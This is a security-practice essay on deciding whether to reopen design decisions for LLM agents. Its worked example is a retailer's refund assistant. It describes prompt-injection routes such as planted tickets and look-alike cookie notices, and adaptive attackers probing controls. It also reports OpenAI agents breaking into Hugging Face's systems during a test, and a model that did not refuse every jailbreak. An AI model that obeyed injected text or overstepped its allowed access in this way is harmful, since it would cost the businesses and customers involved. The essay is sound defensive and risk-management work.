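*CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents its own system, RANDORI, and reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness, though only the system's developers have tested it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in CaMeL's usual tests. The agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. An attacker still can't add actions, but can mislead the agent into choosing the wrong branch with, for example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice.

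Teams can add some of these designs late, but most require a new version of the code that runs the agent.

| Design | Can a team add it to a finished system? |
|---|---|
| Action selector | Yes, for a single risky action such as refunds; using it throughout would mean redesigning the assistant |
| Plan-then-execute | Partly; the tools can stay, but the developers have to replace the code that decides the next step |
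| Dual LLM | Only by redesigning how every piece of untrusted text reaches the model |
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | No; both need a new interpreter, full tool documentation and policies |
| CaMeLoT, RANDORI and the screen-based version | Probably not, since they also change how the agent plans or runs |

There is some evidence against taking only part of CaMeL. *INFUSE* (2026) added a CaMeL-style check before each command in otherwise unchanged command-line agents and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. Progent, another system that restricts what an agent's tools may do, also brought no measurable drop, and it cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which figures were available. Only models trained to resist injection did measurably better. The paper cautions that these results apply to its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, not to every version.

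## Deciding which design decisions to reopen

Most designs that stop injected text from triggering actions need new code for running the agent. By this stage the practitioner may also have found false assumptions about the model, the index and the refund function. A team close to release can't redo everything, so it has to choose which settled decisions to change and what to do about the others.

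### Five responses to a false assumption

| Response | What the team does | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen the decision | Changes the settled decision and redoes the work that depends on it | Redesigns the refund function so that it finds the order and works out the amount itself, without taking either from the model |
| Add a compensating control | Leaves the decision in place and limits the harm | Caps the total that the assistant can refund in a day |
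| Remove or narrow the feature | Releases without the part that needs the assumption, or to fewer people | Launches an assistant that answers questions but pays no refunds |
| Accept the risk | Releases with the risk as it is, after a named person with authority has agreed | Leaves embarrassing but harmless pricing rules in the system prompt |
| Gather evidence first | Runs a particular test before choosing | Spends two days measuring how often a planted ticket triggers a refund |

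Shostack lists four ways to answer a threat: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. Reopening a decision and adding a compensating control would both usually count as mitigation, but it helps to separate them late in a project, because a control such as a cap may take an afternoon and a redesign may take two months. Insurance, his example of transfer, covers some losses but doesn't make the assumption true, so a team that buys it still has to choose one of the five responses for the losses it doesn't cover.

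Gathering evidence is a temporary response, but it can become a way of accepting a risk without admitting it. Before a test starts, the team should write down when it will end, which results would lead to which choice, and what happens if the results are late. The team can skip the test if no result would change its decision.

The boundaries between these responses aren't always clear. Suppose the retailer requires staff to approve every refund. This looks like a compensating control because the assistant's design stays the same. But if the retailer has advertised instant refunds at any hour, it has also removed a feature from the customer's point of view, because someone who asks at midnight now has to wait until morning.

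A reasonable test is whether users lose something the release promised them. If they do, the team has narrowed the feature, and whoever is responsible for the product has to agree. Staff approval of refunds, for example, is a compensating control if refunds always took two days and nobody promised anything faster, and the team can usually arrange it with the help desk. Calling staff approval a control when users do lose something promised would hide the loss from the people who have to explain it to customers.

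### Four questions to ask in order

For each false assumption, the team can ask:

1. Could the worst outcome exceed a limit that the organisation has set?
2. Can a control that doesn't rely on the same assumption contain it?
3. Will the decision become harder to reverse after release?
4. Would anyone notice misuse?

A limit might be "no customer ever sees another customer's address" or "a fault in the assistant never costs more than £50,000 in a month". Microsoft advises teams to set such limits early, because some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. If the retailer has none, the practitioner can describe a specific outcome to a director and ask whether the company would release a product that could cause it, ideally before anyone knows how much the fix costs.

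Almost any disaster is conceivable, so "could" needs a definition. One workable standard is that an outcome could happen if someone can trace a path to it through the diagram, from an attacker or an ordinary mistake, that doesn't require defeating a control the team has tested. If such a path leads to an outcome beyond a limit, the team can't accept the risk, however much money that would save. It has to contain the outcome, narrow the feature or reopen the decision. Microsoft similarly says that if a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm, it should rethink the feature and not accept the risk by default.

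A control may fail to contain the outcome if it relies on the same false assumption as the design. Suppose the false assumption is that the model will obey the refund limit whatever a customer writes. A sterner sentence in the system prompt relies on the same assumption. A second model that reviews the first one's refund requests relies on it in part, because the customer's text may mislead both. A cap in the refund function works even if the attacker has fooled the model. The practitioner can check that the cap would hold against a misled model by replacing the model with a short script that makes the most harmful tool calls she can think of.

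Some shared dependencies are less obvious. For example, a filter that hides other customers' tickets may read labels written by the loading script. If the design wrongly assumed that the script files every ticket under the right customer, the filter will fail on the tickets the script misfiles.

To find out whether a decision will become harder to reverse, the practitioner can ask the developers what will depend on it in six months that doesn't depend on it now. For a shared index, the answer may include another department's search page, thousands of new documents and memory notes based on passages that customers should never have seen. For the refund function, the answer may be nothing, so the team can postpone changing it without adding much work. The index, however, becomes harder to replace with each month of use.

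The last question matters because a compensating control can fail without anyone knowing. If only the yearly audit would reveal wrongful refunds, an attacker could get around the retailer's cap for eleven months. Microsoft says that detecting such failures requires logs of prompts and context, a record of what caused each action, signals when untrusted data has influenced an output, and an audit trail that investigators can use. It also advises planning the response in advance. Software can automatically slow a user down, withdraw access or switch off a feature, but some cases need a person's judgement. Adding a switch that disables only refunds is usually a small change, even after the core design is fixed.

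Detecting misuse helps most when the harm builds up gradually, as with small refunds. It helps much less with a leaked address, because the leak can't be undone. This is one reason to ask the questions in order. Otherwise, a team that is proud of its monitoring may use it to excuse an outcome the organisation has ruled out.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could the worst outcome exceed a limit? | Rule out acceptance | Keep all five responses open |
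| Can an independent control contain it? | Compare the costs of the control and of reopening | Reopen the decision or narrow the feature; accept the risk only if the outcome stays within the limits |
| Will reversal become harder? | Count the higher later cost in favour of reopening now | Waiting is cheaper |
| Would anyone notice misuse? | Rely on the control, with a plan for switching the feature off | Add detection to the cost of the control, or don't rely on it |

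If the team doesn't know an answer and can find out before the deadline, it should gather evidence first.

### A cost comparison

These questions often leave a choice between reopening a decision now and relying on a control for the time being. A simple comparison of costs can then help. It is an illustration and not an established method, and the figures below are invented. The team reopens the decision now if

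N < K + rT + qL

The left side is the cost of reopening the decision now. The right side is the expected cost of waiting, which is the sum of the cost of the control, the losses that continue despite it, and the cost of making the change later multiplied by the chance that it will be needed.

Suppose another company is three weeks from releasing a support assistant and is considering whether to reopen two settled design decisions. All its customers share one index that doesn't record who may read each passage, and its refund tool accepts whatever order and amount the model supplies. Assume an independent control would keep the worst outcome of each decision within the company's limits. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

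| Symbol | Meaning | Shared index | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Cost of reopening now, including delay | 60 + 40 = 100 | 120 |
| K | Cost of the compensating control | 10 | 5 |
| r | Expected loss per month that remains with the control | 5 | 2 |
| T | Months until a later change | 6 | 6 |
| q | Chance that the later change will be needed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| L | Cost of the later change | 150 | 120 |
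| K + rT + qL | Expected cost of waiting | 10 + 30 + 135 = 175 | 5 + 12 + 60 = 77 |
| Cheaper choice | | Reopen now | Compensate |

Reopening the index would take 60 in work, because the developers would have to split the documents again and record who can read each passage. The launch delay would add 40. The control would remove the most sensitive documents from the index but still allow smaller leaks. The company plans to offer the assistant to business customers who will insist on proper permissions, so it will almost certainly need to change the index later, when other products depend on it.

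Redesigning the refund tool would take as much work later as now, since little else will come to depend on it. The company will need the redesign only if it lets the assistant handle larger refunds, and it hasn't decided whether to do that. Meanwhile, a daily cap limits the loss.

Facts about the business can reverse both choices. If the launch depends on a Christmas campaign and the delay costs 120 instead of 40, reopening the index costs 180, slightly more than the 175 for waiting. If the company has already decided on larger refunds, q for the refund tool becomes 1 and waiting costs 137, more than the 120 for the redesign. A security practitioner working alone would probably not know about the campaign or the refund decision.

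### Which estimates matter

The team can also work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes US government guidance that recommends this approach, called threshold or break-even analysis, for rules whose benefits are hard to express in money. Analysts following the guidance work out how small those benefits could be before the rule was no longer worth its cost. In the table, each estimate changes while the others stay the same.

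| Estimate | Shared index: value used | Choice changes if it is | Refund tool: value used | Choice changes if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | Above 175 | 120 | Below 77 |
| K | 10 | Never | 5 | Above 48 |
| r | 5 | Never | 2 | Above about 9.2 |
| T | 6 | Never | 6 | Above 27.5 |
| q | 0.9 | Below 0.4 | 0.5 | Above about 0.86 |
| L | 150 | Below about 67 | 120 | Above 206 |

For the index, the monthly loss doesn't affect the choice, because even if it were zero, waiting would cost 145 and reopening 100. Spending a week estimating how many passages might leak would therefore be a waste, but calling the sales department about q might be worthwhile. If the delay cost 120, the choice would change at a monthly loss of about 5.8. That is close to the estimate of 5, so better evidence about the loss would be worth having.

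The comparison assumes that reopening the decision removes the loss entirely, which a redesign rarely does. It also stops counting losses after T months, even if the later change never happens. For the refund tool, a 50% chance of two more years of losses at 2 a month would add 24 to the cost of waiting, raising it from 77 to 101. That is still below 120, but close enough for the team to check its other figures.

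The comparison also leaves out harm to other people, which is a more serious omission. If a leaked address puts a customer in danger but the company pays nothing, r doesn't change, so the organisation's limits have to cover such harm.

### Objections to multiplying impact by likelihood

The term rT is an expected loss, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its likelihood. Microsoft says setting priorities this way doesn't work for systems on a massive scale. A severe failure that happens once in a million interactions gets a low score, which makes it easy for the team to feel reassured and dismiss it. Microsoft would set priorities by impact and use likelihood to shape the response. A rare but severe failure may need human review and manual escalation, while a frequent one needs automatic controls.

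Part of the objection is about units. Because r is a loss per month, it already accounts for the number of interactions, so a one-in-a-million failure that looks negligible per interaction can still add noticeably to r.

The rest of the objection applies to a company of any size. A monthly expected loss of €5,000 could mean losing €5,000 every month or having a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing €5 million. The comparison treats these as equal, although a small company would survive the first and might not survive the second, so the team should compare the worst outcome with the organisation's limits before calculating anything.

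Impact alone is also a poor guide to priorities. A team can imagine a disaster for almost any part of an LLM application, so every threat could end up with top priority, and the team still wouldn't know where to start. Microsoft's article gives no evidence that teams that rank by impact make better decisions.

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating losses in money. The team rates likelihood and severity on short scales, such as low to high or 1 to 5, and a grid gives the priority for each pair of ratings. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps under 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a matrix can rank risks less accurately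 than guessing would.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this happens. Let severity and frequency run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and suppose frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A threat with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has a risk of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A threat with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a risk of 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low.

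Published standards can produce the same result. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other loses 10 pounds once a week. A US military standard would arguably put both in its highest frequency class and rate the second leak higher because each spill is bigger. A retailer makes the same mistake if it worries more about one wrongful £500 refund than about 200 wrongful £5 vouchers.

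It isn't clear how often this misleads people in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that can pass through blood transfusions in Canada. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, which is the condition Cox warned about. The matrix still ranked the real infections consistently with their calculated risks, although its low category covered a thousandfold range. The order was wrong only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. None of the real infections was a high risk, so this was an easy test. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should use a matrix to inform a decision but not to make it.

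The cost comparison avoids the worst arithmetic problem, which is multiplying ranks. Krisper points out that ranks such as 1 to 5 give only an order, so multiplying them has no meaning, whereas multiplying euros per month by months gives an amount in euros. But the team can still be wrong about every input, and a total of 175 looks more certain than it is. Krisper recommends estimating ranges instead of single values and simulating the results. He is developing a quantitative tool, but the advice is sound and doesn't require software. If r for the refund tool is between 1 and 8, waiting costs between 71 and 113, and compensating is cheaper across that whole range. If q is between 0.3 and 0.9, waiting costs between 53 and 125, so the team can't be sure which option is cheaper.

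Krisper also objects to an engineering method that multiplies severity and likelihood by a score for how easily people can detect a failure. Easy detection can greatly lower the total without reducing the hazard. Asking separately whether the team would notice misuse, as in the fourth question, is better than including the answer in a score.

### Losses from an attacker who adapts

The least reliable number in the comparison is r. To estimate it, the team needs the chance of an attack, the chance that the attack succeeds and the resulting loss, and the attacker influences all three.

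*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this can lead to a bad choice of defence. In its invented example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. The obvious prediction is that the attacker will choose B, which would lead the defender to protect only against B.

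But suppose the attacker can learn in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it will and uses it. Otherwise, he switches to A. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct, but she hadn't accounted for what the attacker could learn.

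Attackers can easily open an account and try different messages on a public support assistant until one works, then use that message on a larger scale. An estimate of €2,000 in monthly losses may therefore be accurate for three months and far too low in the fourth.

Past records can mislead as well. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so improving the defences against A seems sensible. The picture changes when the attackers are divided by skill:

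| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with B. Type A looks more dangerous only because skilled attackers have mostly used it, and a defence that pushes them towards B would make matters worse. A retailer could misread its logs in the same way if skilled fraudsters type into the chat window while amateurs plant support tickets. Published loss statistics need similar caution. *SoK*, a paper by Woods and Böhme on measuring cyber risk, warns that simple statistical relationships can produce spurious results about security.

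Test results can also make r look too low if the testers used only fixed attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), an adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and use the replies to improve the attack. A team can run a smaller version of this test by telling a colleague exactly how the control works and giving them a day to get past it. This tests whether the control can fail, but doesn't measure how many strangers will try to get past it.

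Ezell, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defends using probabilities for terrorism while acknowledging their limits, and suggests testing other approaches alongside them. Probabilities may work better for refund fraud than for terrorism, since a shop sees plenty of fraud and can correct its estimates every month. But a new assistant has no such history, and the team must decide which design decisions to reopen before it has the first month of data.

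### Limits on loss instead of estimates

Brown and Cox recommend decisions that still work if the attacker knows something the defender doesn't. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox suggests predicting the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. A software team can do a rough version of this without mathematics by asking, for each option, what an attacker who had read the threat model would do next, and counting the resulting loss.

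Often the team can replace an estimate of r with a limit that ordinary code enforces, so it doesn't have to guess how clever or persistent an attacker will be. The refund tool is worth redesigning now only if monthly losses exceed about €9,200. If the payment system caps the assistant's total refunds at €250 a day, an attacker can take at most €7,750 in a 31-day month. Waiting then costs at most 5 + 46.5 + 60 = 111.5, which is still less than the 120 it costs to redesign now.

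The cap limits only the money paid out in refunds. The team still has to account for staff time and for honest customers who can't get a refund because an attacker has used up the day's allowance. It should also check whether the assistant can give away anything else of value, such as vouchers, because an attacker who reaches the cap will look for something else to take.

Given these objections, the cost comparison can help a team choose between reopening a decision and compensating for it only when the worst loss is within the organisation's limits and the uncertain figures have an upper bound. It is unsuitable for ranking a long list of threats, and it can't justify accepting the risk of a disaster on the grounds that the disaster is unlikely. If r has no upper bound and the choice depends on it, the team should look for a way to impose one, or narrow the feature until it can.

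### A 2026 framework for choosing controls

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) offer a more formal way to choose controls for an LLM-based system. They apply it to a representative healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads medical records and calls outside tools. They start from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, obtaining records, and making the service unavailable.

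For each goal they draw an attack–defence tree, a diagram of the ways to reach the goal and the controls that stand in the way. Each path has preconditions, such as a stolen login, followed by an execution step, such as injecting a prompt. They score every step with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating software flaws. The score for how easily an attacker could exploit a step is

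E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent numerically where the attacker has to be (attack vector), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. A higher E means an easier attack. If there are several ways to meet a precondition, its score is that of the easiest one. A path is only as easy as its hardest stage, so its score is the lower of the precondition score and the execution score.

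For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the easiest precondition, taking over a user's computer, scores 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the path does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi add 3.60 for the impact of reaching the goal, which gives 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

They then represent each control as a change to one or more factors and rate the effort it takes from 1 (a small configuration change by one engineer) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation). They compare four sets of controls for the same path.

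| Controls | Path score | Overall score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect against takeover of users' computers | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect against all five preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and mark off the text that reaches the model | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five preconditions and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

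Protecting one precondition helps only a little, because an attacker can use the next easiest one. Human approval is the most expensive control listed, but it doesn't lower the score once the preconditions are hard enough. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as useful, because a team can tell when it is about to pay twice for the same reduction. They still recommend approval as an extra safeguard for serious clinical actions.

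The method is better at comparing controls than at ranking threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi score 15 paths before adding controls, and 13 of them get exactly 7.5. Cox described this loss of resolution in risk matrices. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to their choice of high-impact goals and easily reachable systems, and advise readers to look at how much the scores change.

Some of those changes come from the scoring rules rather than from extra difficulty for the attacker. If half of the preconditions are complex to meet and half are simple, the method treats the next step as complex. The paper calls this conservative, but it lowers the score, and a real attacker would use a simple route. The method also gives a filter the same credit whether it stops 70% or 99% of attacks. The researchers based the scores for individual steps on known flaws in other software that they judged comparable,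 and they didn't check those scores by attacking a working system.

A bigger problem for the retailer is that the method holds impact fixed when it compares controls. A daily cap on refunds may be the best control available, but it wouldn't change the score because it doesn't make an attack harder. Many of the measures for preconditions would also do little for the retailer. Stronger logins and secure connections keep impostors out, but a dishonest customer can still log in to his own account and type whatever he likes.

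Nagaraja and Bahsi designed the framework for the early stages of development, and it does not account for the cost of delay or for changes that become more expensive after release. It can help a team whose design is already fixed choose a compensating control, but it cannot help them decide whether to reopen the design instead.

The attack paths are still worth drawing because they show where two decisions share a step. At the company with the shared index, adding permissions would keep strangers' tickets out of a customer's conversation, which would remove one way to trigger a wrongful refund. The expected loss from the refund tool might then fall below €2,000 a month, further weakening the case for redesigning it. Each time the team reopens a decision, it should repeat the cost comparison for the remaining ones.

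## Releasing while findings are still open

A team that relies on a compensating control or puts off a redesign releases its system with a known flaw. Practitioners who join late often promise to work "without blocking delivery". That can mean that the release date holds, that some version of the product ships, or that work unaffected by the findings continues.

Suppose the retailer has tried its assistant on 500 customers and promised to release it, with refunds, to all customers on 6 July. In late June the practitioner reports that the assistant can show one customer's old tickets to another. The developers could take a minute to turn off ticket indexing, but the assistant would then answer too few questions from the help articles alone.

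| Goal | What the retailer does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The date holds | Opens on 6 July with no tickets in the index and no refunds, and passes many questions to the help desk | Promised features |
| Some version ships | Opens on 20 July with small refunds, after adding a filter that shows customers only their own tickets | The date, and larger refunds |
| Unaffected work continues | Sets no new date while the developers rebuild the index; other staff keep improving the help articles | The launch, for now |

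A product manager who hears "without blocking delivery" may expect a launch on 6 July and end up with no launch date. The practitioner should say which goal she means before anyone plans around it.

Security can still stop a release under any of the three goals. The retailer has ruled out showing one customer's address to another. If every version the developers can finish by 6 July might do that, the release date has to move. If the developers can't build any version that avoids it, nothing ships, although staff can still work on the articles.

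### Ways to limit a release

Each of the usual ways to release with open findings limits some harms and leaves others.

| Measure | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | Attacks and accidents, because fewer people use the system | Damage to anyone whose data those users can reach |
| Less sensitive data | What a leak can reveal | False answers, wrongful actions, and leaks of the remaining data |
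| Drafts instead of actions | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Bad drafts that a reviewer approves, and leaks before the review |
| A switch that disables a feature | Everything after someone uses it | Everything before that |
| Spending or rate limits | The total loss in a day | Losses up to the limit, and harms that need only one success, such as a leaked address |
| Extra logging | The time before anyone notices, and doubt about who was affected | The harm itself, plus a new store of personal data to protect |

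A small trial helps only if the team chooses the users well. Suppose one customer in 10,000 would try to defraud the assistant. Among 500 customers chosen at random, the chance of including at least one fraudster is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 50,000, it is over 99%. If customers can sign up themselves, fraudsters will sign up too, so the 5% estimate no longer applies.

The trial also doesn't reduce the damage that one fraudster could do. The assistant's database account can read every customer's orders, so any of the 500 users could expose the data of customers outside the trial. To limit that damage, the retailer would also have to restrict the account to the 500 customers' orders.

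The harm that a switch prevents depends on how quickly someone uses it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own research systems. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The retailer is unlikely to be faster. If it took an hour to switch refunds off, a script obtaining a £200 refund every minute would take £12,000. A daily cap of £1,000 would stop the script after five minutes, even if nobody noticed it.

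Someone should test the switch before the release. It has to work when the model is misbehaving, and it shouldn't leave refunds half paid. At least one person who is awake at night needs permission to use it.

The safety of drafts depends on the people who review them, and in the experiments on human approval, people let many bad actions through. Monitoring can also require a lot of computing. OpenAI's system uses models to examine the actions and reasoning of other models, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The retailer can record refunds and retrieved passages with far less computing, but someone still has to read the logs.

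### What a risk acceptance should contain

A usable risk acceptance identifies the possible loss and a person with the authority to accept it, which a spreadsheet line reading "low risk, accepted by the business" does not do.

Suppose the retailer chooses the launch on 20 July. The new filter hides other customers' tickets, but a customer can still talk the model into requesting a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow. The developers plan to redesign the refund function so that it checks the policy itself, which will take until September. The record might look like this:

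| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| False assumption | The model requests a refund only when the returns policy allows one, whatever the customer writes |
| Worst outcome | Wrongful refunds of £1,000 a day, or £73,000 by the expiry date |
| Control | The refund function checks who owns the order, pays at most £50 per refund and stops at £1,000 a day; tested on 16 July with a script in place of the model |
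| Accepted by | The finance director |
| Owner | The head of customer support, who reviews refunds every week and reports on the redesign |
| Expiry date | 30 September |
| Events that end it sooner | Wrongful refunds pass £2,000 in a week; someone raises a limit; the assistant gains another way to give away something of value |
| What happens when it ends | Refunds switch off until the redesign passes its tests or the finance director signs a new record |

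The finance director can check the figure for the worst outcome because it follows from the cap and the 73 days the record runs, not from a guess about how many customers are dishonest. The expiry date guards against neglect and the events guard against changes to the system, since a finance director who agreed to refunds of £50 hasn't agreed to refunds of £200.

The person who accepts the risk should be accountable for any loss that results. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice, even if the company's rules allow it. The finance director can accept the risk of losing the retailer's money, but she can't accept the risk of leaking a customer's address on that customer's behalf.

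Risks that are reasonable to accept individually can add up to an unreasonable total. This record allows a loss of £31,000 in a 31-day month. If the retailer has decided that faults in the assistant must never cost more than £50,000 a month, a second record of the same size would take the total over the limit. Somebody has to keep the full list and add up the losses. They should also check whether two records rely on the same control, because one failure could then cause both losses.

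### The argument for conditional release

In a conditional release, a team goes live with open findings but promises to meet certain conditions later. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. With the controls in place, the worst outcome before the deadline stays within the organisation's limits.
2. The benefit of releasing now is greater than the harm expected before the deadline.
3. The team will finish the deferred work by the deadline, or will switch the feature off.
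4. So it is better to release now, with conditions, than to wait until the team has closed every finding.

A team can test the first premise before release by attacking the controls. If they fail, the argument ends there.

The second premise is harder to judge because the benefits and the harm may fall on different people. The retailer saves money on its help desk, and most customers get faster answers, but the customer whose account someone misuses suffers much of the harm. Teams tend to overlook one benefit, the information they gain from a release. Real customers ask questions that no tester thought of, and a small release lets the team discover these at little expense. The team learns much less about attackers, who may wait until the assistant is open to everybody.

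The third premise is the weakest. Without it, the first two have to hold for as long as the system runs, and a loss of £1,000 a day comes to £365,000 in a year.

### Whether deferred work gets done

Security debt is the known flaws a team has left in a system. Before a launch, the practitioner has some bargaining power because people want her agreement. She has less afterwards, because the product works, the developers have new features to build, and no other work depends on the fix. The fix may also take more work by then, as with the shared index that other products come to depend on.

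The Dutch interviews suggest that follow-up is weak in ordinary software, since teams there seldom revisited their threat models. But the researchers didn't count how many exceptions stayed open past their deadlines, and no good figure exists for applications built on language models. A practitioner can get a better estimate by checking how many of last year's exceptions teams in her own organisation closed on time.

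Work can also stall after the developers believe they have finished it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers fixed the source code in February 2026 but didn't release a new version, so people using the released versions still had the flaw. OpenAI later found that an attacker could use it to run code on affected systems, and the developers then published updates. They hadn't neglected an accepted risk, because in February they didn't know the flaw was a security problem. But the case shows why a risk acceptance should end when a test on the running system confirms the fix, not when someone marks the task as done.

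Deadlines also slip when the work depends on other people. The EU planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 but postponed them by more than a year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies among the reasons. A team waiting for its provider to add a permission setting may have an equally good reason for the delay, but the flaw remains open while it waits.

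The security researcher Johann Rehberger has a more worrying explanation of why exceptions last, and Willison (2025) quotes the core of it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. It borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that an organisation which ignores a safety rule and gets away with it gradually comes to treat the violation as normal. People have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on this. Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same when they let a model's unreliable output trigger important actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and relax their controls or drop human oversight.

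Six months without a serious incident is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an incident were 10% each month, there would still be a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of six months without one. Even if the chance stays the same from month to month, six months without an incident are compatible with a monthly chance as high as 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The true risk could be higher still, because some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

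A quiet period can still be useful evidence. If the logs record 5,000 attempts by strangers to get a wrongful refund, and the refund function blocked them all, the team has learned much more about that control than if nobody had tried. Rehberger describes how organisations drift, but the passage Willison quotes doesn't measure how many of them do. Willison has long worried that nobody will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

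A team can make the third premise more believable by having the feature switch off by default. Under an ordinary exception, the feature stays on if everyone forgets about it, whereas the retailer's record switches refunds off on 30 September unless somebody acts. The finance director can still renew the exception, and might do so without reading it when busy, so renewal should require a new test and approval from someone more senior. After two renewals, the team should assume that it will never do the redesign and repeat its cost comparison using the loss over the system's whole life.

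### Hard gates

A stricter organisation might use a hard gate, a rule that nothing goes live until the team has closed every serious finding. This removes the need to trust anyone's promises. Critics usually reply that hard gates lead teams to avoid review. If a finding can block a developer's launch, she has a reason not to mention the tool left over from the demonstration. She might call the product an experiment, or split it into changes too small to require a review.

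This reply has little evidence behind it. It fits the Dutch practitioners' complaints about rushed and box-ticking threat models, but those complaints don't show that teams hid anything, or that they would have been more open without a rule.

If conditional approval is always available, teams may ask for it instead of fixing problems that would take an afternoon. Practitioners may also stop reporting hard problems because they know someone will accept the risk.

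It is probably best to have a few hard gates on outcomes and use conditional approval for everything else. "No customer can retrieve another customer's address in our tests" is a good gate because a team can pass it by removing tickets, adding a filter or rebuilding the index. "The security team has signed the threat model" is a poor one because the team could sign a bad threat model. The organisation should set its gates before anyone knows which product they will delay, and the practitioner should join the next project early enough that findings are easier to report.

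### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its work on a model it was preparing to sell. The decision followed its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules from December 2023 for recognising dangerous capabilities and planning a response. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

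In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a safe release needed "a little longer", in a post quoted in Fiegerman's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (2026).

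Unaffected work continued. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. The company reported great cost and delays.

OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That incident didn't involve Astra, but it led to a separate two-week pause in some training. OpenAI also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

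On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. The release had a known weakness, because Astra did not refuse every request that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitoring were meant to catch some of the rest.

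OpenAI warned that its monitoring might stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may get the chance to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops, so companies that build products on Astra have to plan for interruptions.

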